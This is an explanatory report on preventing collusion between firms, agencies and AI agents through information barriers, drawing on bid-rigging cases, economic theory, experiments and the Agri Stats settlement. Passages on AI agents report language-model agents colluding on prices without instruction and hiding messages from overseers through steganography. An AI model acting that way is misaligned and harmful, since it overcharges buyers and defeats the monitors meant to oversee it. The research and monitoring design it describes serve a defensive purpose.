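# Preventing collusion by restricting and monitoring communication between firms, agencies and AI agents

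## What collusion needs and what an information barrier is

Collusion is coordination between parties who should act independently, for their own gain and at others' expense. Rival bidders collude when they set their prices together, as do an inspector and a factory owner when they agree on what the inspector will overlook. Collusion usually depends on the parties passing information to each other, so one way to prevent it is an information barrier, which controls what they can tell each other.

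A small case from Idaho shows how little communication collusion can need. Early each year the US Forest Service takes bids from companies that supply fuel trucks to wildfire camps. A company offers a truck to a dispatch centre at a daily rate and earns money from it only if the centre calls it. When a fire breaks out, the centre generally calls the cheapest truck first. Kris Bird and Ike Tomlinson competed in this market. In the US Department of Justice's *Amended Elements and Factual Basis* (2025), Bird admitted that he and Tomlinson agreed on their bids by phone and text message from 2015 to 2023. For 2022, Bird agreed to bid $2,900 a day in Boise so that Tomlinson would rank first there. Tomlinson's company won a rate of $2,890.

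The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) reproduces an earlier exchange, from 2017, that sets out the bargain: Tomlinson at $2,549 and Bird at $2,560 in Boise, and Bird at $2,590 and Tomlinson at $2,600 in Salmon. Each man had the lower price in one place. In June 2025 a court sentenced Tomlinson to twelve months in prison and Bird to three, and ordered Bird to forfeit about $1.54 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Second Owner of Fuel Truck Supply Company Incarcerated for Bid Rigging* (2025).

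### Explicit and tacit collusion

Bird and Tomlinson colluded explicitly, which means they reached their arrangement by communicating about it. In tacit collusion, the parties only observe and react to one another's actions. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's price signs and change their own prices within minutes. An owner who cuts the price gains almost nothing before the other follows, so both may keep prices high without discussing them.

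*Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) separates the problem of starting a collusive arrangement from the problem of running it. Firms may need to talk to start the arrangement but not to run it. If they meet once, agree on terms, and then only watch each other's prices, economists would still call the collusion explicit, while lawyers would probably call it a "tacit agreement". This difference in vocabulary causes confusion, because some economists study only how a cartel runs and call it tacit even where the firms must have talked at the outset. An information barrier has to be in place before that first conversation, because the firms may not need to communicate again afterwards.

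### Three requirements, and the information each one uses

Firms that act together as a monopolist earn more than firms that compete, yet many attempts at collusion collapse. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) attributed this to the difficulty of detecting cheating, since each member of a cartel gains by secretly breaking the agreement. Competition authorities now use three requirements for collusion that they credit to him. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for its member countries' competition authorities, firms must reach a common understanding, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and credibly punish deviations.

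To reach a common understanding, firms must agree on more than one price. Buyers differ in how much they order, how urgently they need it and how promptly they pay, and Stigler expected a cartel to want a price structure that reflects these differences. Each additional class of transaction gives the firms more to settle. To settle these terms, they use information about the future, such as intended prices, planned capacity, or which markets each firm means to enter. The Idaho text messages consisted almost entirely of such information.

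Most of Stigler's paper is about detecting cheating. Suppose each customer who receives a secret discount has a 1% chance of letting a rival hear of it. If the cheater gives the discount to *n* customers, the chance that some rival learns of it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 customers and nearly 100% for 1,000. Cheaters therefore give secret discounts to a few large buyers, and the other firms usually have to infer the cheating from the customers they have lost, some of whom left for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) likens the problem to that of a gambler on a losing run who has to decide whether the die is unfair.

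Stigler calculated how much business a cheater can take before a rival should grow suspicious. He assumed that a firm suspects foul play when it loses regular customers at a rate one standard deviation above the average, that is, by more than a typical chance fluctuation. With two sellers, *n* regular buyers and a probability *p* that a buyer returns to his usual seller, his formula reduces to

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

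as a share of a seller's average sales. If 95% of buyers normally return, the cheater can take 6.9% undetected when there are 20 buyers, but only 1.5% when there are 400. If only 80% return, the figure for 20 buyers rises to 12.6%. Noise protects the cheater, and so protects competition. Firms that swap sales figures remove the noise, because they can then tell a rival's price cut from a general fall in demand. A barrier around those figures keeps the noise in place.

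Buyers can also undo the barrier by disclosing bids. Stigler pointed out that a government which opens sealed bids in public, with every bidder's name and price, gives a cartel the best means of catching members who cheat. In Idaho the Forest Service kept bids confidential only until it awarded the contracts. On one wiretapped call, a conspirator assumed that outsiders would look at Bird's existing rate before they bid. Presumably Bird and his partners could check one another's rates in the same way.

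The third requirement, credible punishment, depends on the same information as detection, but firms need it quickly. In Stigler's account, the other firms punish a price cut by matching it once they discover it, which removes the cheater's advantage. The longer they take to discover it, the more the cheater earns. Tomlinson seems to have understood this. According to the indictment, he tried to recruit a new competitor in 2020 and explained that if he ever failed to deal honestly with that company, trust would be gone, the two sides would be "back to battling", and neither would make any money. The competitor recorded the conversation and declined to join.

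### The parts of an information barrier

An information barrier is a set of rules, technical limits and checks that keeps specified information from passing between specified parties. Whoever builds one has to make five decisions.

The first part is the parties, including any intermediary, such as a trade association or a data firm, through which they could reach each other indirectly. The second part is the protected information. Between rivals, this is competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts about prices, output, costs or plans that help a rival predict or check a firm's conduct. It has to cover more than prices. The food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which the European Commission fined €329 million in 2025, also discussed which countries each would enter, as Fortune (2025) reported. The third part is the permitted channels. The two companies used both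 email and WhatsApp, and a rule that covers only company email does little if staff have another app on their phones.

The other two parts are the monitor and the consequence of a breach. The monitor is a person, body or program outside the parties that checks whether they keep to the barrier.

The Forest Service had some of this. Each year its bidders had to sign a certificate of independent price determination, promising that they had not consulted competitors about their prices, how they calculated them or whether they would bid, and that they would not disclose their prices to competitors before the bids were opened or the contract awarded. The certificate identified the parties and the protected information fairly precisely, and a false signature had consequences. But it relied on the bidders' word, and Bird signed falsely every year while the scheme ran. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid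 (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, observe that such certificates make later prosecution easier but do not physically stop anyone from communicating. The certificates in Idaho did help the prosecutors after eight years.

The definition includes the word "specified" because a barrier that blocked everything, though easier to supervise, would usually be a mistake. The OECD lists several benefits of sharing information, including better investment decisions when firms know the trend of total demand and a more stable financial system when banks pool data on risks.

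### Three settings

Collusion between rival firms is the classic case and has the most law and evidence. The firms have separate owners and little need to discuss their prices or plans with each other, so a private exchange on these subjects is suspicious in itself.

Units of one organisation, by contrast, have good reasons to talk every day, as do public bodies and those they oversee. A bank's lending staff may learn things about a client that its traders could exploit, yet the two groups share much else. A regulator cannot do its job without meeting the firms it regulates. The barrier therefore has to keep certain subjects or people out of an otherwise legitimate relationship. Idowu and colleagues describe two methods from public administration: independent observers who sit in on procurement meetings and bid evaluations, and staff rotation, so that no official grows too close to a particular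 company.

The newest setting is AI agents, which are AI systems that take several steps towards a goal, often using tools and exchanging messages. Idowu and colleagues distinguish two forms of collusion among them. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and agents built on language models can hide messages inside innocent-looking ones, a practice called steganography. An operator who runs all the agents can log every message or remove a channel altogether, which no employer can do with its employees' private conversations. Agents are harder to punish than people, because a developer can alter a banned agent slightly and release it as a new one, and investigators may be unable to tell which part of a network, or which stage of its training, produced the collusion.

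### Where the law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require some kind of agreement. Firms that charge the same high price because each expects the others to do so have not made an agreement, and Green and colleagues say Section 1 does not cover this conduct. The boundary is unclear because courts look for some central direction behind the parallel behaviour and have wide discretion over how much to require.

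Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is worded more broadly. It prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Under the case law summarised in the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do and what it expects them to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that reveals its own plans or influences theirs, if the aim or effect is to distort normal competition. Courts presume that a firm which receives a rival's plans and stays in the market uses them, unless it publicly distances itself from the contact or reports it to the authorities. Parallel prices alone prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

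Some authorities can also act against an exchange of information by itself, without showing that the parties fixed a price or divided a market. Portugal's competition authority sanctioned fourteen banks on this basis in 2019 for exchanging data that included their credit spreads, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that such an exchange can infringe Article 101. According to the OECD, Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an exchange alone did not establish an agreement, and in 2020 the legislature amended the statute to cover exchanges expressly. Mexico made a similar change in 2025. In the United States, courts generally judge a standalone exchange under the rule of reason, which means they examine whether that particular exchange tends to harm competition.

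Harm can be hard to prove. Norway's authority succeeded against three grocery chains that collected and shared each other's shelf prices several times a day. The authority showed that rivals could match any price cut within hours, so each chain had little reason to make one. Spain's authority lost a case about daily cigarette sales data, partly because it had not shown how the market would have developed without the exchange.

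Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, rejects the usual focus on communication. He compares it with a prohibition on all coordinated price increases that authorities can effectively detect and sanction, and argues that the focus on communication rests on misconceptions and makes detection complex and costly. He has a point about the harm, since a buyer who overpays loses the same amount whether or not the sellers communicated. But a compliance officer could not tell from a ban on coordinated prices which messages to stop. And whatever the law prohibits, a barrier can only stop messages, so firms will still watch each other's prices.

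### The order of work

That limit decides where to begin.

1. Check that communication matters. If the parties can coordinate just by watching one another, a ban on talking will cost money and change little.
2. Decide what may pass. The same sales figures can be harmless in a market with many different sellers and dangerous in one with three similar ones.
3. Set the contact rules: who may meet or write to whom, through which channel, about what, and in what form.
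4. Appoint a monitor who does not depend on the parties, and give that monitor access to the records and the power to act on a breach.
5. Watch both messages and outcomes. Parties who know that someone reads their messages may move to a phone call, but they still have to submit their bids. In Boise the two men's rates were $11 apart in the 2017 plan and $10 apart in the 2022 awards, and an auditor could have asked about that without a wiretap.

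## When collusion depends on communication and when it does not

Sellers who meet repeatedly in the same market can sometimes collude without communicating, depending mostly on how many of them there are and how soon they notice a price cut.

### How long a price cut can go unnoticed

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and have the same unit cost. While they all charge the same high price, they earn a total profit of π per period and split it equally. A seller who slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns all of π each period until the others react, *k* periods later. After that, everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. The discount factor, δ, is the weight sellers put on next period's profit. If a period is a week and δ is 0.95, a dollar of profit next week is worth 95 cents today.

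A seller who keeps to the high price can expect

(π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A seller who undercuts can expect

π(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

Undercutting does not pay if 1/*n* is at least 1 − δᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The condition above combines two results from *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), one for any number of sellers who react after one period and one for two sellers who react after several. The profit π cancels out, so the condition does not depend on the size of the market.

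With δ at 0.95 a week, the longest delay that a silent arrangement can bear falls quickly as sellers join:

| Sellers | Longest delay before the others react |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13 weeks |
| 3 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 1 week |

Undercutting is more tempting with four sellers than with two, because a seller can quadruple its profit rather than double it, and it gives up a quarter of the collusive profit in every later period rather than half.

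The result is sensitive to δ, and a seller with a weekly δ of 0.95 is very impatient. A firm that can borrow at 10% a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998 if only the interest rate matters. Two such firms could tolerate a delay of about seven years, and four could tolerate about three. A δ of 0.95 makes sense if the sellers also see roughly a one-in-twenty chance each week that something will end the arrangement, such as a new competitor or a product that makes theirs obsolete. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the prospect of entry makes collusion harder, because the sellers have less future profit to lose, and that growing demand makes it easier as long as nobody enters. A designer will therefore learn more from examining what could disrupt the market than from looking up interest rates.

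The formula changes slightly when sellers have unequal market shares. A seller with a share of *s* keeps to the high price if δᵏ is at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest seller is the most likely to undercut. With a 10% share and the same δ of 0.95, it will undercut if it can get away with it for three weeks. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the shares themselves, since they usually differ because costs or products differ, and those differences also hinder collusion directly.

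### Why sellers who could collude in silence still talk

The condition shows whether a high price could last, but not how the sellers would reach it. The two fuel truck owners in Idaho, for example, bid once a year and could probably see each other's rates after the awards, so *k* was about one year. At an interest rate of 10%, their yearly δ would have been about 0.91, far above the one half that two sellers need. In theory, that was high enough to keep rates high without communicating, but they still had to settle who would rank first in Boise and who in Salmon, which a high δ does not determine.

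Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory explains little about how an industry coordinates on one of the many possible collusive outcomes. They suggest that coordination is easy when the technology is standard and the products are nearly identical, because each firm can work out the monopoly price for itself. When products differ, firms may see everything their rivals do and still disagree about whether, for example, a Christmas promotion or an improvement in quality breaks the understanding. Rivals who can talk can quickly settle such disagreements.

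Communication can also help with the problem that Stigler studied, the detection of secret price cuts.

### Secret price cuts

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, so they cannot tell weak demand from a rival's secret extra output. Ivaldi and colleagues set out a simpler version by Jean Tirole, in which two sellers each see only their own price and sales, and demand vanishes in any period with probability μ. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether demand vanished or the other seller undercut it.

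If the sellers always forgave a bad period, each would cheat and blame the market. If they never forgave one, the first stroke of bad luck would end the arrangement for good. The best they can do is to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, keep it up for *T* periods, and then return to the high price. If *V* is the total profit each seller can expect, discounted to today, then

*V* = (1 − μ)(π/2 + δ*V*) + μδᵀ⁺¹*V*,

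and neither seller cheats as long as

δ(1 − δᵀ)*V* ≥ π/2.

The left side is what a seller loses through a price war, and the right side is the half of the market it would gain by cheating. The sellers want *T* to be as short as this condition allows, because they will sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated.

With δ still at 0.95 a week, a two-week price war is enough to deter cheating if demand vanishes in one week out of ten, and the sellers lose about 16% of what they would earn if they could see each other's prices. If demand vanishes in four weeks out of ten, they need six-week wars and lose about two thirds. If it vanishes in more than about 47% of weeks, even an endless price war would not deter a cheater, and silent collusion is impossible.

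Sellers could recover the lost profit by sharing reliable information, so it measures both their incentive to talk and how much a barrier to communication can achieve. The lost profit is small in a calm market, but in a noisy one a barrier can keep the price at the competitive level instead of the monopoly level.

Sales reports can help firms collude even if nobody can verify them, as Awaya and Krishna (2016) showed in *On Communication and Collusion*. They used Stigler's setting, in which firms see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. The firms report their sales to one another each period and start a price war if the reports do not fit together. While all the firms charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so truthful reports tend to fit. After a secret price cut, the cheater's sales become a poor guide to its rivals' sales, which makes it hard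 to invent a figure that fits their reports. Under the right conditions, firms that exchange such reports can come close to monopoly profits, while equally patient firms that do not communicate cannot.

The argument holds only if firms' sales move together closely under collusion. Where each firm's sales depend mostly on its own luck, even honest reports would not match, so exchanging them would be of little use. Still, a barrier should not exempt sales figures just because they are unverified claims. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) extends the analysis to aggregate data. Spector (2022), summarised by the OECD, examines markets where verified sales data appear only after a delay. In these markets, early reports, even unverifiable ones, let firms notice a shift in market shares sooner and correct it without a price war.

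### What people do when they can chat

Theory does not establish whether real people need to talk to collude. Records of actual cartels cannot establish it either, because most cartels that left records were ones that talked. Laboratory experiments can vary communication while holding everything else constant.

For *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) recruited 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University. The students played in pairs and changed partners after each round. In the first period of a round, two players who both chose a high price earned 60 points each. If one chose a medium price and the other a high price, the first earned 114 and the second lost 24. In the second period, which represented the future of the market, the players earned 120 each if both chose high and 30 each if both chose low. A player who cheated in the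 first period and got the low outcome in the second finished with 144 points, compared with 180 for a player whose pair colluded in both. Collusion could therefore survive only if the players understood that cheating would lead to the low outcome.

Ten rounds without communication were enough to destroy it. The share of players choosing the high price in the first period fell from 12% to 4%, while 86% ended up choosing the low one. From the eleventh round, Cooper and Kühn gave each group of students a different way to communicate:

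| What players could send | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Remained rare |
| A form proposing prices for the first period | Rose, then almost disappeared by round 20 |
| A form that also proposed what to do afterwards, depending on the first period | Rose, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | Rose, declined until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each period | Rose and stayed high |

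Threats harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable were the most effective messages. Sending such a threat lowered the estimated probability that a player would cheat by 40%, and receiving one lowered it by 26%. Making a promise reduced a player's cheating by 19%, but receiving one did not reduce it. Players with the longer form could have made the same threats, but the punishments they threatened were too mild.

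The result for chat before each period contradicts the theory Cooper and Kühn tested. The theory predicts that players who can talk after someone cheats will agree to forgo punishment, because it hurts them both. Earlier threats to punish cheating would then not be credible, and collusion should fail. The students did punish cheaters less financially, but they also scolded them "with high frequency and great enthusiasm", which seems to have worked as a punishment. A designer should therefore not assume that contact is harmless once prices are set.

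The experiment somewhat supports limiting the form of messages where a complete ban is impractical, since players who had to use forms did no better in the long run than players in a competitive market would. But I am wary of relying on it heavily.

Students who changed partners every round had little time to learn what a given form could convey, whereas real rivals may use the same form for years. Cooper and Kühn also chose payoffs that made silent collusion unlikely, so their results apply to markets where communication matters but do not show how common those markets are.

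The studies above never removed chat once they had introduced it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, removed it partway through and also varied the number of sellers from two to eight. Chat raised profits in markets of every size, but most in medium-sized ones. This fits the condition above, because two sellers can often collude without talking, while a large group struggles to sustain collusion even when its members talk. Groups that had used chat continued to collude successfully after it was removed. An authority that breaks up a cartel therefore cannot rely on ending communication alone to restore competition.

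### Programs that raise prices without messages

Pricing programs provide the strongest evidence that collusion can arise without communication. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which each seller used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate with the profit it earns. The programs could see past prices but could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to collude. They settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, then gradually raised it again over several periods.

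Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit them once they are in use. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (*Collusion by mistake*, 2024) argued that the high prices can result from too little experimentation during training, and found that programs which explored more thoroughly competed harder. On that view, the programs have failed to learn how to compete, and a better program would fix the problem. Dorner (*Algorithmic collusion*, 2021) objected that the simulated markets were too simple to pose most of the problems engineers face in real ones, and thought it was too early to change the law for self-learning programs.

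The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The OECD reports that this happened only in local markets where more than one competing station had adopted them. If the algorithms had merely helped each station judge demand better, a station that was the only adopter in its market should have gained too. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had no record of which stations used algorithms and inferred this from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. It also does not rule out every form of contact between the owners. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain without some interaction between the algorithms.

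The objection about training does not apply to language models, because a firm can use one off the shelf. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 run rival firms for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. It was not told that its competitor was a program. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

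Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In one set, they told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but they were clearly higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a monopolist. A few ordinary words in a firm's instructions can therefore affect competition even if its staff don't intend this. Asking the model would not help them either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it answered that it would not.

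To find out whether the agents' written plans helped keep prices high, researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The wording of a plan therefore had a modest effect on the price.

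Whether the agents punished each other enough to deter undercutting is less certain. Fish and colleagues' estimates imply that if a competitor permanently cut its price by a dollar, an agent would eventually cut its own by about 20 cents under the profitability instructions and about 3 cents under the others. Both responses are much weaker than the price war in the textbook condition. The estimates are averages over mostly small price changes, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger reaction. But the agents may have kept prices high partly because they were reluctant to cut them, regardless of how the competitor would actually have responded.

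High prices may not require threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2025) considers a seller that uses a standard learning algorithm, which earns about as much over time as the best fixed price would have. If a second seller then sets prices for its own profit, near-monopoly prices can follow, even if its strategy ignores what the first seller does and so cannot punish it. A monitor who looks only for retaliation would miss these cases.

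The results with language models have held up so far in further tests, though many of these tests come from the same team. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and with firms that use different pricing programs or face unequal demand. They also found similar behaviour in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to supply and divided the market between them. Dorner's objection about simplicity still applies, since Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complications of real ones. His doubts about whether programs could learn to collude at reasonable cost look much weaker than they did in 2021.

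Message channels can still enable collusion. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

### Signs that tell the cases apart

No single feature of a market settles the matter, but several together usually give a fair idea:

| What to look at | Collusion probably needs communication | Collusion can probably do without it |
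|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Several | Two or three |
| Rivals' prices | Secret or negotiated | Posted, and visible within hours |
| Demand | Erratic, so lost sales prove little | Steady, so lost sales suggest a price cut |
| What the sellers must settle | Who gets which customer, contract or area | One price for a standard product |
| Past contact | None | An earlier cartel or regular meetings |
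| Who sets the price | People who decide now and then | Programs that react to each other's prices |

The condition at the start of this section connects the number of sellers with the visibility of prices. A designer can estimate how long past price cuts went unnoticed and compare that with the longest delay that collusion could survive. If four sellers with a weekly δ of 0.95 take two months to discover a secret discount, they need a faster source of information to collude, and a barrier should target whatever could provide it. If they discover the discount overnight, a ban on exchanging prices will do little. The answer depends heavily on δ, so the designer should repeat the calculation with a higher value before concluding that the sellers cannot collude without communicating.

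Markets where firms can see each other's prices may be at greater risk of collusion, because this transparency allows firms to collude without exchanging information. The OECD's list of risk factors classes already transparent markets as lower risk because a further exchange of information adds little to what firms can see. That is correct for the exchange, but it does not mean the market itself is at lower risk of collusion.

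If prices are already high when the designer arrives, the designer has to work out whether the sellers are coordinating silently or just face little competition. Dorner suggests looking at how sellers respond when a rival cuts its price. A firm that lowers its own price to win back customers is competing normally, but one that goes lower than its short-term interest can explain is giving up money to punish the rival, which is much stronger evidence of collusion. The absence of such punishment is weaker evidence that sellers are not colluding, because mild reactions can sometimes sustain high prices too.

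If sellers seem able to collude without communicating, changing how the market works may help a buyer more than restricting or monitoring communication. The US government, for example, has bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that when auctions are larger and less frequent, each bidder can gain more by undercutting the others now, and the others must wait longer to retaliate.

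## Deciding what information may pass, and through whom

Where rivals need to communicate to collude, the designer of a barrier has to decide what they may still tell each other. A total ban would block legitimate uses of industry information, such as judging whether a firm's costs are too high. The designer can sort information by its subject, age and level of detail, how often firms share it, whether outsiders can really get it, and the kind of market in which it is shared.

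### Sorting an item of information

Competitively sensitive information, above all prices, needs the closest review. Costs and output are also sensitive because firms can use them to predict prices, as the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains in its case against Agri Stats, a company that shared data among US meat processors. Intended prices and planned output should not pass in any form. Most other information, such as reports of workplace accidents, can pass unless it reveals prices, costs or output.

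A figure's age matters only relative to how long the figure stays accurate. If a product's price changes every week, last quarter's price is a poor guide to today's, but a price in an annual contract signed three months ago will apply for another nine months.

How often reports come out affects how soon firms can notice a price cut. If a monthly report comes out a month after the period it covers, a cut made on the first day of that period stays hidden for about two months. A weekly report that comes out a few days after the week ends exposes the same cut in less than two weeks.

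The designer should allow only as much detail as the legitimate purpose requires. A plant manager who wants to know whether her feed costs are high needs the industry average, and perhaps the average for the quarter of plants with the lowest costs, but she doesn't need to know which plants those are.

Firms often defend an exchange by pointing out that the information is public. A useful test of this defence is whether a customer could get the same information as quickly, as cheaply and in as convenient a form. The Norwegian grocery chains NorgesGruppen, Coop and Rema 1000 let each other's "price hunters" into their shops to read thousands of shelf prices several times a day, and in 2024 the country's competition authority fined them a total of 4.9 billion kroner. The prices were on public display, but no shopper could have read that many so often.

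The type of market also matters. When there are only three similar sellers and demand is steady, each can trace a change in the figures to a particular rival, but it can't do so when there are thirty varied sellers.

Rivals who swap figures directly may lie to each other. An intermediary who audits the figures removes that doubt, but the Justice Department considers an exchange more dangerous when its information is reliable. An intermediary should collect and combine data without telling participants who else takes part or advising them on prices. It should also keep staff who see one firm's raw data from working for another firm.

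### What an average gives away

Publishing only an average can still reveal a firm's figure, because each participant can subtract its own figure from the total. Suppose two firms report their prices and receive the average, 10.4. The firm that charges 10.0 knows that the two prices add up to 20.8, so its rival must charge 10.8.

A new firm's price can be just as easy to work out. If five firms have an average price of 10.0, their prices add up to 50. When a sixth joins and the simple average moves to 10.1, the six prices add up to 60.6. If the other five haven't changed their prices, the new firm charges 10.6. Anyone with both reports can calculate this, even an outsider. The same subtraction works when a firm leaves, or when one report covers a region and another covers the same region without one town.

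With three firms, a firm that knows only the average price can't be sure what its two rivals charge, but a second statistic can reveal both prices. Say a firm charges 10.0 and learns that the average is 10.4 and the variance, a measure of how spread out the prices are, is about 0.107. The other two prices must add up to 21.2, and only 10.4 and 10.8 also fit the variance. The firm still doesn't know which rival charges which price, though a price list might show it. The Agri Stats settlement requires the company to delete variance fields to prevent this kind of reverse engineering, according to *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (Danks, O'Toole and Stephen, 2026).

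Aggregate data can help firms collude even when it hides each firm's figures. Awaya and Krishna's 2020 paper on cartels found that publishing the firms' total sales can make nearly perfect collusion possible in circumstances where collusion would otherwise fail. This challenges the usual argument for allowing aggregate data, which is that firms can't punish a cheater they can't identify.

A simplified example shows why. Four firms normally sell 100 units each. In a slump that cuts demand by 10%, each sells 90 and the total falls to 360. If instead one firm secretly cuts its price and takes ten sales from each of the others, those three also sell 90 each, but the cheater sells 130 and the total stays at 400. A firm that sold 90 can't tell from its own sales which of these happened, but it can if it also knows the total. It still won't know who cheated, but it can punish the cheater anyway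 by starting a general price war, which will hurt every firm.

Combining firms' data protects their identities better than it protects competition. In a market with few sellers, the combined figures also need to be released after a delay.

### Agri Stats

Agri Stats is an Indiana company founded in 1985. According to the complaint the Justice Department (2026) published with the settlement, all the major US chicken, pork and turkey processors sent it data straight from their accounting systems. Its staff audited the data, converted them to common measures and sent them back in "books" hundreds of pages long. To receive data, a processor had to supply complete data for all its plants.

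The weekly sales reports contained information between 6 and 13 days old. For each product, they showed a processor its price rank and how its price compared with the national average and with the top quarter of prices. They also showed how much more it could earn by charging what the others did. A processor that ranked fifth out of six could raise its price with some confidence, since its customers had few cheaper suppliers to switch to. Some product categories had only two processors, few enough for the subtraction above to work.

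Agri Stats also sold advice, often using the same employee to advise several competitors. An executive at Smithfield, a pork processor, summed up that advice as "Just raise your price." The production reports could also lead companies to limit supply. In 2009, the head of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to expand, because he saw from Agri Stats information that nobody else was going to.

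Grocery chains and restaurants could not buy any of this. An Agri Stats employee explained to a restaurant group that Agri Stats would be in a bad position if a buyer opened a negotiation with Tyson by citing profit figures from its reports.

The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, estimated what the exchange did to prices:

| What changed | His estimate |
|---|---|
| Pork reporting stopped | Prices fell by up to 14.7% |
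| Turkey reporting stopped | Prices fell by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon reporting began | Prices rose by over 20% |
| Bacon reporting ended | Prices fell by about 8.6% |

In the chicken industry, where reporting never stopped, he compared products marked as cheap in the reports with those marked as expensive. In a competitive market, high prices should fall about as often as low prices rise. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a cheap product as to lower the price of an expensive one.

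These figures are one side's evidence, and no court tested them at trial. "Up to" also means that 14.7% and 13.6% are the top of a range. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026) calls the halt in pork and turkey reporting a natural experiment, but it was imperfect. Agri Stats stopped those reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits over price-fixing, and the threat of such suits might have made processors more cautious about prices anyway. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reported that a judge had approved settlements involving six turkey producers. A few months after the halt, the pandemic disrupted the whole meat trade. Rysman adjusted for other influences on prices, but events like these are hard to adjust for fully. The bacon result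 is more persuasive because prices moved in the expected direction both when reporting began and when it ended.

The settlement restricts price data more than other data. Agri Stats must stop its sales reports and any advice drawn from pricing information. It may still report on production, costs and labour, but with limited exceptions it may give only industry or quartile averages, without plant-level figures, rankings or participants' names. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if they reflect a decision about production. Agri Stats must offer most of its reports to any interested buyer for no more than the average price that small processors pay.

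The 45-day rule works by calendar month. Figures for February can appear on 1 April, when they are 32 to 59 days old, or about six and a half weeks on average. In the last section's example, four very impatient sellers could not wait that long to discover a price cut, but two could wait twice as long.

The rule on concentration looks looser still. For statistics that cover at least half of a meat segment's sales, Agri Stats needs data from three processors, and one of them may account for up to 70% of the data. Suppose a firm that accounts for 15% charges 10.0, sees a weighted average of 10.7 and knows roughly how large the others are. If it assumes that the other small firm charges between 9.5 and 10.5, it can calculate that the large firm charges between about 10.9 and 11.1. The same calculation works for costs, which Agri Stats may still report. If there were at least five firms and each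 were limited to 25% of the data, this method would narrow a rival's figure only to within about 1.0 either way, which is less precise than the firm's starting assumption of 0.5 either way.

Another objection to the settlement, from the anti-monopoly group Economic Liberties (2026), is that processors may still put sensitive information on a public website, which would let them evade the settlement's purpose. Their customers would at least see that information too, though this does not always help, as the Danish concrete case below shows. Agri Stats' president said the old reports had helped chicken producers expand production and cut costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

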